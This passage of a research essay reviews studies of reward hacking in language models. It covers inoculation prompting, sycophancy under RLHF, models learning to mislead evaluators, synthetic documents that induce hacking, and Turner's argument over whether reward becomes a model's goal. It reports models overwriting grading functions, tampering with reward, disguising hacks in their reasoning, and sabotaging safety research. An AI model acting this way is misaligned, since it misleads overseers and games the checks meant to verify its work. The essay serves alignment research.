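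The result is also weaker evidence about ordinary reinforcement learning than the paper's title suggests. Reinforcement learning normally uses the same prompt for sampling and training. The second model was trained this way, and it hacked less. Azarbal and colleagues say that switching prompts between sampling and training is almost certainly not why current frontier models hack. They are more broadly concerned that anything in training that makes a model reason more about hacking could increase hacking, however well the grader detects hacks.

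One commenter argued that when a model reaches a right answer through written reasoning, the loss makes it nearly certain that training will make that reasoning more likely. It is less certain that training will strengthen the hidden computation that produced the text, because the update follows whatever change most easily makes those tokens more probable, and this could be a different computation. If two medical summarizers write nothing about their rater, training would therefore probably strengthen different habits in them, though this is not guaranteed.

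### The same answers under different instructions

Research on *inoculation prompting* provides more evidence that identical outputs can teach different policies. Developers keep the training answers unchanged but add an instruction to produce the answers' undesirable feature. After training, they use the model without that instruction. Two groups introduced the method at about the same time, and both used only supervised finetuning.

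The closest case to a perfect grader is in *Inoculation Prompting*, where Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained Gemma 2B Instruct on greatest-common-divisor problems. In each problem, a user proposed a solution and asked whether it was right. The user was always right, so each training answer truthfully confirmed the solution, praised the user and worked through the steps. The model still learned to agree with users who were wrong. "Confirm what the user says" and "check the solution" fit the training data equally well, just as the grader-pleasing and truthful policies do in agreement cases.

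Wichers and colleagues then added a line to each training prompt, such as "Behave as if the above solution is correct." Most of these lines reduced the model's agreement with wrong users, usually with slightly lower accuracy on the original task. Just changing "Behave" to "Respond" removed much of the benefit. Irrelevant lines, such as an instruction to answer in English, worked poorly, so the benefit did not come simply from using different prompts in training and testing.

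They found similar effects with worse training data. One model was trained entirely on programs that passed the visible test by hard-coding its answer. With two of the four inoculating instructions they tried, it still wrote more correct programs after training than before. In general, the instructions that most strongly drew out the behavior before training worked best, with a correlation between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of the five cases. Choosing instructions this way failed in the fifth case, where the untrained model did not follow them at all.

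In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) finetuned GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics questions in Spanish and in all capital letters. Without any added instruction, the model learned both habits and carried them over to unrelated conversations. When they trained on the same answers but added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to each example, the resulting model answered in English, still often in capitals. When the added instruction was about capitals instead, the model answered in Spanish with normal capitalization.

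Their explanation is that training changes a model less when the answers are less surprising. If the prompt already makes Spanish words probable, training puts little pressure on the model to speak Spanish in general. The capitals are still improbable, so the model learns to use them in general.

Tan and colleagues tested this explanation by first teaching a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish and one called Alice writes in capitals. They then trained it on capitalized Spanish answers under the prompt "You are Bob." The prompt suppressed the learning of Spanish about as well as an explicit instruction to speak it, but had no such effect on a model that had not learned about Bob. The prompt "You are Alice." had the expected effect, but a weaker one. Because the training answers and the prompt were the same with and without the knowledge about Bob,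 that knowledge must have changed what the model learned from them.

If beliefs about graders work the same way, a model that expects its grader to reward flattery might be more likely than a model without that expectation to treat a flattering answer as a response to that grader rather than as its normal way of speaking. This extrapolates from facts about Bob, and the weaker result for Alice suggests that such effects are not very reliable.

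### Where inoculation breaks down

The suppressed trait remains in the model. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained on a narrow bad behavior, such as writing insecure code. Such training often produces *emergent misalignment*, in which a model also starts to give harmful advice and endorse extreme views on unrelated subjects. Inoculated models usually passed the standard tests for this, but they misbehaved when given a prompt, even a harmless one, that resembled the one used in training.

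Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Hitler's biography and 3,000 ordinary examples, using an inoculating prompt that told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. When asked its name without a system prompt, the inoculated model almost never claimed to be Hitler, while models trained without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the training prompt restored, the inoculated model claimed to be Hitler nearly every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back at a substantial rate. Results varied greatly between training runs, and a different inoculating prompt produced a much narrower trigger. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) treats the inoculating phrase as a learned trigger and tries to remove its effect by training the model to answer as it would without the phrase.

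These failures are as informative about the third assumption as the successes. They indicate that the model learned a conditional policy, in which the undesirable behavior depends on features of the context. Models trained with and without the added instruction can look the same on one set of prompts and behave very differently on another. The final answers in the training data are not enough to determine which policy a model has learned.

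It is less clear how much of this applies to reinforcement learning. Dubiński and colleagues did not test it, but they tested two of its features. One is that the model learns from its own answers. They trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them, using either its own false answers or another model's. When the training prompt was used again, 11.6% of GPT-4.1's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if it had trained on its own answers, and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. Training on a model's own answers also reduced misalignment substantially in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

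The other factor is written reasoning. In a similar experiment on DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 18.4% in the original setup without reasoning and 3.1% when the training answers included full reasoning. It was 6.3% when the experimenters generated answers with reasoning and then deleted the reasoning, so the reasoning text accounts for only part of the drop. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" explains the behavior in the same way an inoculating prompt does. If so, a model's written reason for giving an answer affects what it learns from giving it.

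The main evidence from reinforcement learning is an Anthropic result that Dubiński and colleagues discuss. When Anthropic told models during training that reward hacking was acceptable, the models still learned from hacks that earned reward, but the emergent misalignment that followed fell by 75% to 90%. Anthropic has started to use this method in training Claude. In these runs, Anthropic sampled from the models and trained them under the same prompt, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. When it instead rewrote the prompts after sampling and used supervised finetuning, misalignment remained, especially on tasks where the model acts as an agent.

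## What training reinforces when the grader is wrong

The objection is that when the grader is wrong, training favors the policy that the grader scores highest, regardless of what the model knows about the grader. In several studies, models learned to match their graders' mistakes but showed no sign of knowing about the graders. These studies don't show whether a model with that knowledge would learn the same thing, as quickly and in as many situations.

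### Agreement learned from people's preferences

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes even when it is false. It often grows stronger when developers train a model on human preferences. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, trace the increase to the raters' choices, using a calculation in which the model's knowledge of its raters plays no part. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.)

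They consider an idealized form of training that pursues reward but penalizes the model for moving far from its starting policy. The best policy under those terms reweights each answer by e^(βr), where r is the reward model's score and β sets how hard training pushes. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it does not. The rate of agreement then changes by

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

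with both averages taken over the starting policy's answers. This is the selection term of Price's equation, with ω equal to e^(βr) divided by its average.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers, every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction, and β is 1. Training multiplies the odds of agreeing by e (about 2.72), which raises the rate to about 40%. With the same scores and β, a model that starts out agreeing only 0.1% of the time would end at about 0.27%. Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect almost disappears if the model is confident of its own answer from the start. How much training amplifies a grader's mistake therefore depends on both the starting policy and the reward.

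The reward gap comes from raters' comparisons of agreeing answers with correcting ones. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, it scores agreeing answers higher on average when the log-odds of choosing them, averaged over these pairs, are positive. The reward model can therefore favor correction even if raters choose the agreeing answer in most comparisons. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time on nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time on the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09.

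Shapira and colleagues added a user's wrong suggestion to factual questions. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the suggestion and 64 that corrected it. Publicly available reward models gave the endorsements a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. The researchers then had an ordinary model write several answers to each prompt and kept only the one with the highest score. As the number of candidates grew, the kept answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the reward model favored agreement, and less often on the rest.

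Keeping the highest-scoring of several answers changes no parameters, so the model learned nothing in this test, including about its grader. Selection alone made the mistake more common, which strongly supports the objection. But the reward models favored correction on most prompts, so a blanket habit of agreeing would lose reward more often than it gained. A policy has to distinguish the prompts where agreeing is rewarded from those where correction is, and a habit can do that only where the mistakes follow a pattern that can be learned from scores alone.

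### Wrong answers that became more convincing

A model can also learn to make its own mistakes harder to catch. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with models of about seven billion parameters. In the first, the model read a passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. A reward model scored the result. In the second, the model wrote programs and earned reward for passing the two easiest tests. The people who later judged the outputs took no part in training and had three minutes for each passage question and ten for each program.

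Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but the evaluators approved more of their answers. On questions that a model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted wrong answers much more often afterward:

| Task and source of reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Passage questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
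| Programs, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained models made up more convincing evidence. Their wrong programs were harder to read and could still pass every test an evaluator wrote. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness. Those models became more accurate, and they misled evaluators far less often when they were wrong. The difference seems to have come from flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

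Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the code behind these results (*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*). On the passage task, the reward models did not receive the passages, so they could not identify the right answer. The model in training received only the opening of each passage, and 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original setup, the trained model chose the same letter about 98% of the time.

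They then gave both models the full passages, switched to a newer language model with room for them, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. When they restored the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance but the hacking did not return, so the original result depended on more than the shortened passages. They tested only the general reward model and did not repeat the human evaluations. About a third of the prompts in the programming task were also cut short, a milder version of the same flaw. The original researchers told them that limited information was a deliberate part of a realistic design.

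The criticism changes what the passage result shows, because the experiment was very different from the case in dispute, where a grader is mostly reliable but makes a few regular mistakes. In the experiment, the model usually had no basis for believing either answer and its grader could not recognize the truth, so the model could learn little except how to persuade. The study is still fair evidence that training can make a small model more persuasive, apparently without the model needing to reason about who is judging. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimizing for human approval rewards misleading people, and say that this has happened in production systems trained on user feedback.

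### A preference that passed through scores

A model can take on a grader's preference that never appears in anything the model reads or writes. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small language models write lists of numbers or invented words. A judge, which in the main experiment was a copy of the same model, scored each list by the probability it assigned to that list. They gave the judge a preference for one animal, either through finetuning or with a system prompt, such as one about loving elephants. The rules for the lists excluded animal names, and the model writing the lists saw no text from the judge.

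Each run had a twin with the same starting parameters and a judge that preferred a different animal. After 80 updates, Kim and Choi compared the probabilities that the two students gave to each animal's name in questions about preferences. They made this comparison for 48 combinations of student, judge, type of list and pair of animals, and excluded two whose lists failed a validity check. In 17 combinations, the students moved detectably toward their judges' animals. In six of those 17, the students had written only numbers.

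These effects are small. A transfer score of 0.035, which is within the detected range, means that the relative probability of the two names differs by about 7% between the twins. The animal a student named in its own answers rarely changed. But an intervention confirmed that the preference was transferred through the part of the reward on which the two judges differed. In two combinations, Kim and Choi removed only that part and kept the part the judges had in common. The students changed about as much overall, but the transfer disappeared.

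Their explanation is again a covariance. A judge with a preference for elephants gives slightly higher scores to certain lists, and making those lists more probable happens to shift the student's parameters toward the same preference. The preference transfers only if both networks link the same lists to the same animal. When the judge came from another model family or was a larger model, Kim and Choi detected no transfer in any single combination. They also tested judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers. They detected a shift at some point in seven of 12 combinations, and in four it reached the students' answers. Six shifts remained at the end of training, two of them opposite to the judge's preference.

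The students had no way to know what their judges liked, so a grader's traits can reach a model that knows nothing about the grader. However, preferring elephants did not increase a student's reward, which depended only on the lists. This trait hitchhiking therefore does not show that a model can learn to please a grader it knows nothing about.

### A mistake has to turn up before training can reward it

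None of these models had to search for what their graders rewarded. Flattery, confident arguments and slightly different lists all turn up in a model's ordinary output, so training could reinforce them from the first updates. Other grading mistakes reward something that the model would almost never do. If an exploit has probability p on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in N attempts is

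1 − (1 − p)^N

If a model has a one-in-a-million chance of trying an exploit on each attempt, the chance that it tries the exploit at least once in 100,000 attempts is about 10%. If knowledge of the grader raised the chance per attempt to 1%, the model would try the exploit about 1,000 times.

This assumes that every prompt offers the opportunity. If the grader's mistake affects only one prompt in 1,000, 100,000 attempts include about 100 opportunities. Even an exploit with a 1% probability per opportunity would appear only about once, and in more than a third of runs it would not appear at all. A head start therefore matters most when the grader's mistake is rare.

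After an exploit has appeared, it still has to spread. In the idealized training that Shapira and colleagues analyze, each round of equal strength multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer by the same factor, k. The number of rounds needed to reach even odds is then

t = ln((1 − p)/p) / ln k

With k at 1.1, this takes 145 rounds for an exploit that starts with a probability of one in a million and 48 rounds for one that starts at 1%. Making the exploit 10,000 times as likely at the start only cuts the number of rounds to about a third. If training worked this way, the model's knowledge of its grader would change only how soon the outcome occurs.

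The formula overstates how much training reinforces rare answers, because ordinary training changes a model only through the answers it samples. Geodesic, an alignment research group, illustrates this with a toy model that chooses among a few actions. The average push on each action is its advantage multiplied by its probability, so training barely reinforces a rare action however well it scores. Under that rule, with two actions, raising the probability of one to 50% takes more than 9,000 times as long from one in a million as from 1%. These results don't carry over directly to a language model, where an update on one task also affects the others, but the size of the difference suggests that training may effectively never reinforce some rare exploits, rather than just reinforcing them slowly.

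In one of Geodesic's simulations, honest work earned an average reward of 0.8, because the model could solve only 80% of the tasks, while hacking always earned 1. When the two started out equally likely, the model learned to hack. When hacking started out rare, the model learned honest work first and turned to hacking only if training continued long enough. With small samples, chance led some runs to learn hacking from starting points where a calculation based on averages predicted honest work over the same number of steps.

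The second assumption, that training is equally likely to find either policy, is therefore false when training is limited and one policy starts out much rarer. The advice that follows from the objection also needs qualifying, because keeping a model ignorant of its grader could leave some exploits undiscovered for an entire run. Correcting the grader is still safer, since it removes the reward for an exploit however the model finds it.

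None of this shows that exploits usually come from knowledge of the grader. Ordinary habits can also lead to them. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports that models learning software engineering earned reward by recovering finished solutions from elsewhere in the project's files. Programmers often look through those files for good reasons, so a model might do the same without considering its tests. The developers removed the leftover solutions and protected the tests from changes. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares two closely related models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, on the same tasks and links reinforcement learning to substantially more hacking. Neither result comes from varying what the models knew about their graders.

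### Planting beliefs about reward hacking

Researchers can vary a model's knowledge of its graders with *synthetic document finetuning*, which trains the model on invented documents that treat a claim as true, so that it comes to believe the claim. Hu, Wright and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in January 2025, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*. They generated two sets of documents about Anthropic's model, Claude. The pro-hacking set described a Claude that always hacks its reward when it can, in training environments that are easy to exploit. The anti-hacking set described a Claude that never does so, in environments that are completely secure.

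The two sets used words related to reward hacking about equally often, and neither demonstrated a hack. Comparing them therefore separates the effect of the claims from mere exposure to the subject. The researchers tested the models on tasks that tempted them to cut corners, and measured how often they hacked and how often their written reasoning was about reward:

| Model and measure | No documents | Pro-hacking | Anti-hacking |
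|---|---|---|---|
| Largest test model, hacking | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku, hacking | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |
| Largest test model, reasoning about reward | 0.5% | 7.3% | 2.2% |
| Claude Haiku, reasoning about reward | 0.1% | 4.5% | 0.3% |

Two other models each departed from the pattern in one direction. In these two, the pro-hacking documents nearly doubled the hacking rate before training had rewarded hacking, which raised p in the discovery calculation. The anti-hacking documents lowered the rate, which suggests that a model that falsely believes its grader is perfect will try fewer exploits.

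The most blatant hack, replacing the function that grades the model's code, remained very rare. After brief training on answer format alone, Haiku attempted it in 0.09% of cases with the pro-hacking documents, 0.02% without documents and 0.01% with the anti-hacking ones. But the pro-hacking rate is more than four times the rate without documents, and reinforcement learning draws so many samples that even a rare hack could occur and be reinforced.

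More realistic later training erased the worst effects. Attempts to replace the grading function fell to zero, or so close to zero that the difference could be chance. Deceptive behavior also returned to its usual level, apart from a rise in deceptive reasoning from 0.1% to 1.5% in one version. Some milder effects survived, including slightly more reward hacking and, in most versions, some difference in political flattery. These effects tended to be larger after reinforcement learning than after supervised finetuning. Hu, Wright and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning uses the model's own samples.

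A further experiment took models that showed little reasoning about reward after supervised finetuning and trained them with a grader that accepted both honest solutions and hacks. All of them hacked more by the end, whichever documents they had trained on, but the models trained on the pro-hacking documents reasoned about reward much more often than the others. As the objection predicts, the models did not need the planted beliefs to exploit this grader. The beliefs did change the reasoning that accompanied the hacks. The result cannot show which belief mattered, because the documents made claims about Claude's character as well as about its graders.

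### Knowledge of particular exploits

MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave models knowledge of specific hacks, through prompts or documents, then trained them with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where the hacks worked. According to the summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), the models learned to hack and then misbehaved more broadly, for example by sabotaging safety research.

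Jose and Stastny ran a similar experiment with Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, and 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. Before the reinforcement learning, they trained one group of models on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. Nearly all of that group's runs were hacking after 10 to 15 updates. The group without the documents learned to hack more slowly and less reliably, but the runs that did learn also ended up hacking almost 100% of the time.

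This looks like the formula's pattern for even odds, where a head start changes the timing more than the final result. But both groups had hints about the hacks in their prompts, so the experiment has no uninformed group for comparison. The documents also conveyed a favorable attitude along with the extra facts, and Jose and Stastny think both made hacking easier to learn. We don't know how much of the speed came from the facts alone.

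In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues at Meta trained four open models on documents about how a software-testing environment works, then gave them 500 steps of reinforcement learning on difficult programming tasks. The prompt did not mention hacking. A flawed grader supplied the reward, and a stricter one checked the same programs without affecting training. All four models learned to write programs that passed the flawed grader but failed the stricter one.

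Two of the four models came to rely on one exploit and a third on another, while the fourth adopted its exploit later and used it less. Training with the same flawed grader can therefore produce different behavior in different models, which is evidence against the idea that the reward alone determines the result. The models' written reasoning was a poor guide to what they had done, because it hid or disguised about 30% of the hacks by two of the models and nearly all of those by the other two.

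The most useful comparison would be with the same models' hacking rate after the same reinforcement learning but without the documents. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues report an indirect version, in which they gave other models examples of the trained models' passing programs as references. With examples from one source, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro copied the exploit in more than half of their submissions, while GPT-5.5 almost never did. Examples from models that had only the documents, or only the reinforcement learning, led to almost no hacking. This suggests that reinforcement learning alone produced few of these exploits, but it does not measure how many.

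They also described the exploits in the prompt, sometimes with an instruction not to use them. The instruction delayed and reduced the hacking but did not prevent it. Such an instruction discourages an exploit but also reveals it to the model.

### From one grading mistake to others

A habit learned from one grading mistake will usually apply only to that mistake. But a model that knows about many of its grader's mistakes might exploit all of them after earning reward from a few. Marks and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) built a model to behave this way so that teams of investigators could practice uncovering its hidden aim. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) repeated the work with Llama 3.3 70B in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*.

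Their documents described 52 supposed biases in reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate even where it makes no sense. They then trained the model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the answer that exploited more biases relative to the other. They held out five biases for testing and tried to filter out every training example that involved them. Afterward, the model exploited the five held-out biases more often than it had after training on the documents alone.

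Training rewarded none of those five behaviors, so they cannot have increased just because the model repeated what was rewarded. The model must have used information from the documents. An analysis of its internal activity also found one feature that was active both when it exploited several unrelated biases and when it processed the documents describing them, so the behaviors may share a mechanism.

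Whether the exploitation spread to held-out biases depended on the training method. When Sheshadri and colleagues finetuned the model on the high-scoring answers, it exploited the practiced biases more than before but the held-out ones less. They suspect that their filter missed some examples in which a held-out bias was relevant and the answer ignored it. Finetuning on those examples would teach the model to ignore the bias too, while training on pairs of answers responds only to differences between the two.

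Sheshadri and colleagues also tested whether the model was following graders or any stated preference. The model read several news articles, one of which attributed a new preference either to reward models or to someone else, such as an academic reviewer. Llama followed the reward models' preferences only slightly more often, and the difference could easily have been chance. In the Haiku model from the original project, the difference grew by 11 percentage points over training. That is better evidence that a model uses its knowledge of graders than the held-out biases alone, but Anthropic designed that model to please reward models. Sheshadri and colleagues likewise produced many of their training answers by telling the model to maximize its score and giving it the opening of a plan to exploit the biases. Knowledge of graders can lead a model that was rewarded for exploiting some of their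 mistakes to exploit others that were never rewarded, but these experiments don't show how often that would happen in ordinary training.

The objection's formula leaves this out because it treats every disagreement case as equally available to a policy. Suppose the grader's 30 mistakes in the 1,000-question example are of ten kinds, with three of each, and the model has so far earned reward from only four kinds. A policy of habits that match those four kinds earns 12 extra points. A policy that can work out the other six from knowledge of the grader earns all 30. Each mistake is worth the same to both policies, but the second can exploit more of them. With enough further training, the first policy might also earn all 30, provided the model eventually happens upon every kind of mistake.

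A model's beliefs can also change what else it learns from the same exploit. Jose and Stastny trained Llama on about 19,000 documents that described reward hackers as judging ethical questions by their consequences. The model gave consequentialist answers much more often only when it was trained on these documents and also learned to hack through reinforcement learning.

This influence is hard to steer. The models trained on documents presenting hacking as acceptable described it favorably in every type of test, but after learning to hack, they behaved worse than models that learned to hack without the documents. Their runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for the others. Inoculation prompting prevented the broader misbehavior in models without the documents. Jose and Stastny suspect that the model had already learned to link hacking with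 misconduct in pretraining, and that the documents strengthened this link although they were meant to break it.

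## Whether a trained model comes to want reward

When researchers planted beliefs about reward hacking, they gave the model the idea of exploiting a grader. It is unclear whether ordinary training on reward would lead a model to pursue reward without being given that idea. If it always did, every capable model would have a use for knowledge of its graders. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, argued that training on reward does not by itself make a model pursue reward.

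### Turner's argument

Turner calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it earns a lot of reward and reliably prefers getting reward without finishing the task to finishing the task without reward. Such a summarizer would choose a perfect score for a blank page over an accurate summary that nobody scored. The definition concerns choices, so a model could meet it without representing reward. Turner's definition also differs from Højmark and colleagues' definition of reward-seeking, because a coding model that thinks about its tests in order to write a correct program is a reward optimizer only if it would give up the correct program for the score.

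Turner claims that reinforcement learning will not, in general, make models care about reward primarily and for its own sake. Reward changes the computations that produce actions, and those computations need not be about reward. In Turner's example, someone goes out for pizza with friends. The taste triggers reward in the brain, and learning strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to the bite, such as noticing that the pizza shop is nearby. Reward does not automatically create thoughts about reward. But if the person had already been thinking about how rewarding the pizza would be, learning would strengthen that thought too, and enough meals like this could produce someone who cares about reward itself.

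The mathematics of the update fits this description, since nothing in the calculation requires the model to represent its reward or aim at it.

Turner also imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Training strengthens its ways of recognizing and picking up trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, Turner sees no reason for it to seize the button, because training has never strengthened a tendency to act in order to get the button pressed. The researcher Quintin Pope adds that the robot might want control of the button to stop people from changing its aims, but that would be a different motive from wanting reward.

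Some theorems guarantee that reinforcement learning finds the policy with the most reward. Turner replies that real systems do not meet the theorems' conditions, because a system that tried every available action would soon destroy itself. Similarly, a drug might be extremely rewarding, but nothing in a person's learning process forces them to try it.

In November 2022, Turner corrected his essay's suggestion that reward only strengthens existing computations, since it can also create new ones. In September 2023, he limited the essay's argument to model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO, which adjust a policy directly from the rewards of sampled attempts and do not plan with a learned model of the world. The group-relative method described earlier is also one of these methods.

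### What the argument implies about graders

The argument weakens the case for worrying about grader knowledge, because rewarding a model does not by itself make it care about whoever gives the reward. But it also counts against the objection's third assumption because, according to the argument, reward acts on the computation that produces an answer.

A very small model can illustrate both effects. Suppose the medical summarizer chooses between an accurate summary and a misleading one, and writes the misleading one with probability

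p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a·g + b·h))

Here g is 1 when the network is representing what the rater has read and 0 otherwise, and h is 1 when it is representing the abstract's claim. The weights a and b set how strongly each representation favors the misleading summary. If that summary earns d more reward, a basic policy-gradient update changes the weights, on average, in proportion to

change in a = d × p(1 − p) × g

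change in b = d × p(1 − p) × h

Two copies of the summarizer can behave the same way and earn the same average reward before an update, yet learn different policies from it. If both weights are zero in each copy, each writes the misleading summary half the time. Both represent the abstract's claim, but only the first also represents what the rater has read. With d at 1 and a step size of 1, the update raises b to 0.25 in both copies and a to 0.25 only in the first. If both copies then summarize a paper without an abstract, and both represent what the rater has read, the first will write the summary that suits the rater about 56% of the time and the second 50%.

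In agreement cases d is 0, so neither weight changes on average. If g is 0, the weight a does not change, however large the reward, so training has no direct effect on knowledge that the network holds but is not using. That knowledge might not stay inactive, because a real network has many layers and training can also change what it represents. In the first copy, the representation of the rater was active but did not affect the summary, since a started at zero, and training still connected the two. Turner accepts that learning can make such connections but considers this only one way an agent's motives might develop. In his view, the most direct route to a reward optimizer starts with an agent that already acts for the sake of reward.

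A model's knowledge before reinforcement learning therefore matters. In 2022 Turner considered whether training might strengthen early thoughts about reward until they became a motive. He answered that a robot working in a blue room might just as well think about the color of its walls, and that there was no reason to expect either thought. He has since withdrawn this answer. Language models have read about reward during pretraining, so they can already have such thoughts when reinforcement learning begins, and Turner now writes that training on human feedback "may well reinforce such thoughts". On this view, contrary to the objection, knowledge from pretraining can change what training strengthens.

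Turner suggests a way to train a reward optimizer on purpose. Developers would tell a model to complete tasks to maximize a numerical reward, then train it on the resulting answers, perhaps with the instruction removed. This closely resembles the experiment in which Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner made a model hack more by training it on honest answers.

### Whether reward hacking refutes Turner

By 2025, reward hacking was common enough that people asked Turner whether it had proved the 2022 essay wrong. Turner replied that December in *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, which separates two behaviors that people call reward hacking. In *specification gaming*, a model finds an unintended way to produce highly scored output, for example by writing the expected test results directly into a program. In *reward optimization*, a model tries to increase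 the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the function that calculates it. Turner considers nearly all observed reward hacking to be specification gaming, which the essay was not about.

As evidence, Turner cites an Anthropic experiment that gradually encouraged Claude to modify its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the training did not produce a general eagerness to tamper, but much weaker evidence about other ways of pursuing reward. Turner acknowledges that there are no experimental data on reward optimization without tampering, because different motives can produce the same behavior. A model's written reasoning does not settle its motive either. A model that writes "to get higher reward" might mean only that it wants to do well, might be repeating how AI systems talk in its pretraining text, or might want reward,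 either as a means to something else or for its own sake.

The distinction can be hard to apply. One commenter on the follow-up described a model that was told to make a function run quickly and overwrote the timer so that it always showed zero. Another commenter classed this as specification gaming because the timer, like a camera, supplies information to the reward function but is not part of it. By that reasoning, tampering with the camera in Christiano and colleagues' vault would also be specification gaming. Turner could therefore be right about reward optimization even if models routinely deceived their graders.

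A third commenter placed OpenAI's o3 between the two behaviors. In this commenter's view, o3 tries to "solve the task", sometimes in strange ways that training never specifically rewarded, but its idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what people intended. It probably would not overwrite its reward if it could. A model like this can use what it knows about its graders without wanting reward for its own sake, so evidence that models don't seek reward for its own sake does not settle how much that knowledge matters.

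Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than he did in 2022, partly because pretraining text associates advanced AI with pursuing reward. He still predicts that it will not arise spontaneously from reinforcement learning. A published result would count against this prediction only if it showed a trained system choosing more reward over task completion more than 70% of the time, across varied settings, and also trying to influence the reward signal itself. The result would not count if the system had been instructed to maximize reward or trained on demonstrations of doing so. A summarizer that only exploited its rater's trust in abstracts would not meet these conditions.

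### Planning, selection and the choice of method

Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on machine learning, argues that Turner's conclusion fails for systems that plan. *Model-based* methods learn how an environment works and use that knowledge to compare actions before taking one. In the forum discussion *Why do you think that a model-based approach will outperform a model-free approach?*, Gwern argues that such an algorithm will learn to optimize reward if an outer training process can train it, even if the outer process does no planning itself.

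Gwern's example is a choice between two levers, only one of which gives a reward. A network without memory learns to pull the left lever, and if the reward moves to the right lever after training ends, it keeps pulling left. The same policy-gradient method, which does not plan, can train a network with memory to use a record of its past rewards and learn that the reward sometimes moves. If the reward then moves after training, this network might pull the wrong lever about five times before switching to follow the reward, even though its parameters are fixed.

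Turner agrees that a system pursues reward if it mainly searches for the actions with the highest reward. But he disagrees about AlphaZero, which plays board games using both search and a neural network trained to evaluate positions. He expects it to aim at things that came with reward in the past, such as winning or capturing pieces, rather than at reward itself. Gwern replies that a long enough search reaches the end of the game and corrects the network's mistakes, and that such programs sacrifice pieces to make a win more certain.

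Part of this disagreement is about words. In a board game, winning and reward are the same event, so the program never faces the choice in Turner's definition between reward and the task. The lever example matters more for the question about graders, because it shows that policy-gradient training can produce a policy that changes its behavior when it gets new evidence about what earns reward. A summarizer with such a policy could adapt to a new rater without caring about reward for its own sake.

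Other critics argue that selection pushes toward systems that are good at getting reward, because training favors policies that score well and researchers keep the methods and models that reach high scores. Turner accepts that training selects for reward but denies that this is enough to produce systems that aim at it. Evolution selected for passing on genes but did not produce animals that aim to do so. Training also selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects equally for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects.

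This answer works well in agreement cases, but in disagreement cases the two aims can earn different rewards, so selection can favor one over the other. Critics of the essay argue that a well-informed policy that does whatever it expects to earn reward will tend to outscore one that tries to complete the task, and that this is a strong reason to expect gradient descent to favor the first policy. Turner answers that a higher score does not explain how training would produce that policy, since a model learns only from what it tries.

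Turner adds that an agent might deliberately avoid the reward. A robot that cares about putting trash away and understands its training could predict that pressing the button would make it care less about trash, and so decide not to press it. This reasoning could plausibly lead an agent to avoid a button, but it is less persuasive when applied to graders' everyday mistakes. A summarizer encounters misleading abstracts in training without looking for them. Shapira and colleagues' results on flattery suggest that models often produce answers that a mistaken grader would favor before they have any reason to avoid such answers.

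More cautious critics think the answer depends on the algorithm, because "reinforcement learning" names a kind of problem that many methods can solve. In his essay, Turner allowed that the choice of algorithm might affect whether an agent comes to value reward, but he had not yet analyzed how pretraining a language model first would change the starting point. A policy-gradient method can produce either a fixed habit or a policy that follows reward, so the result also depends on what the model knows at the start and which tasks it trains on.

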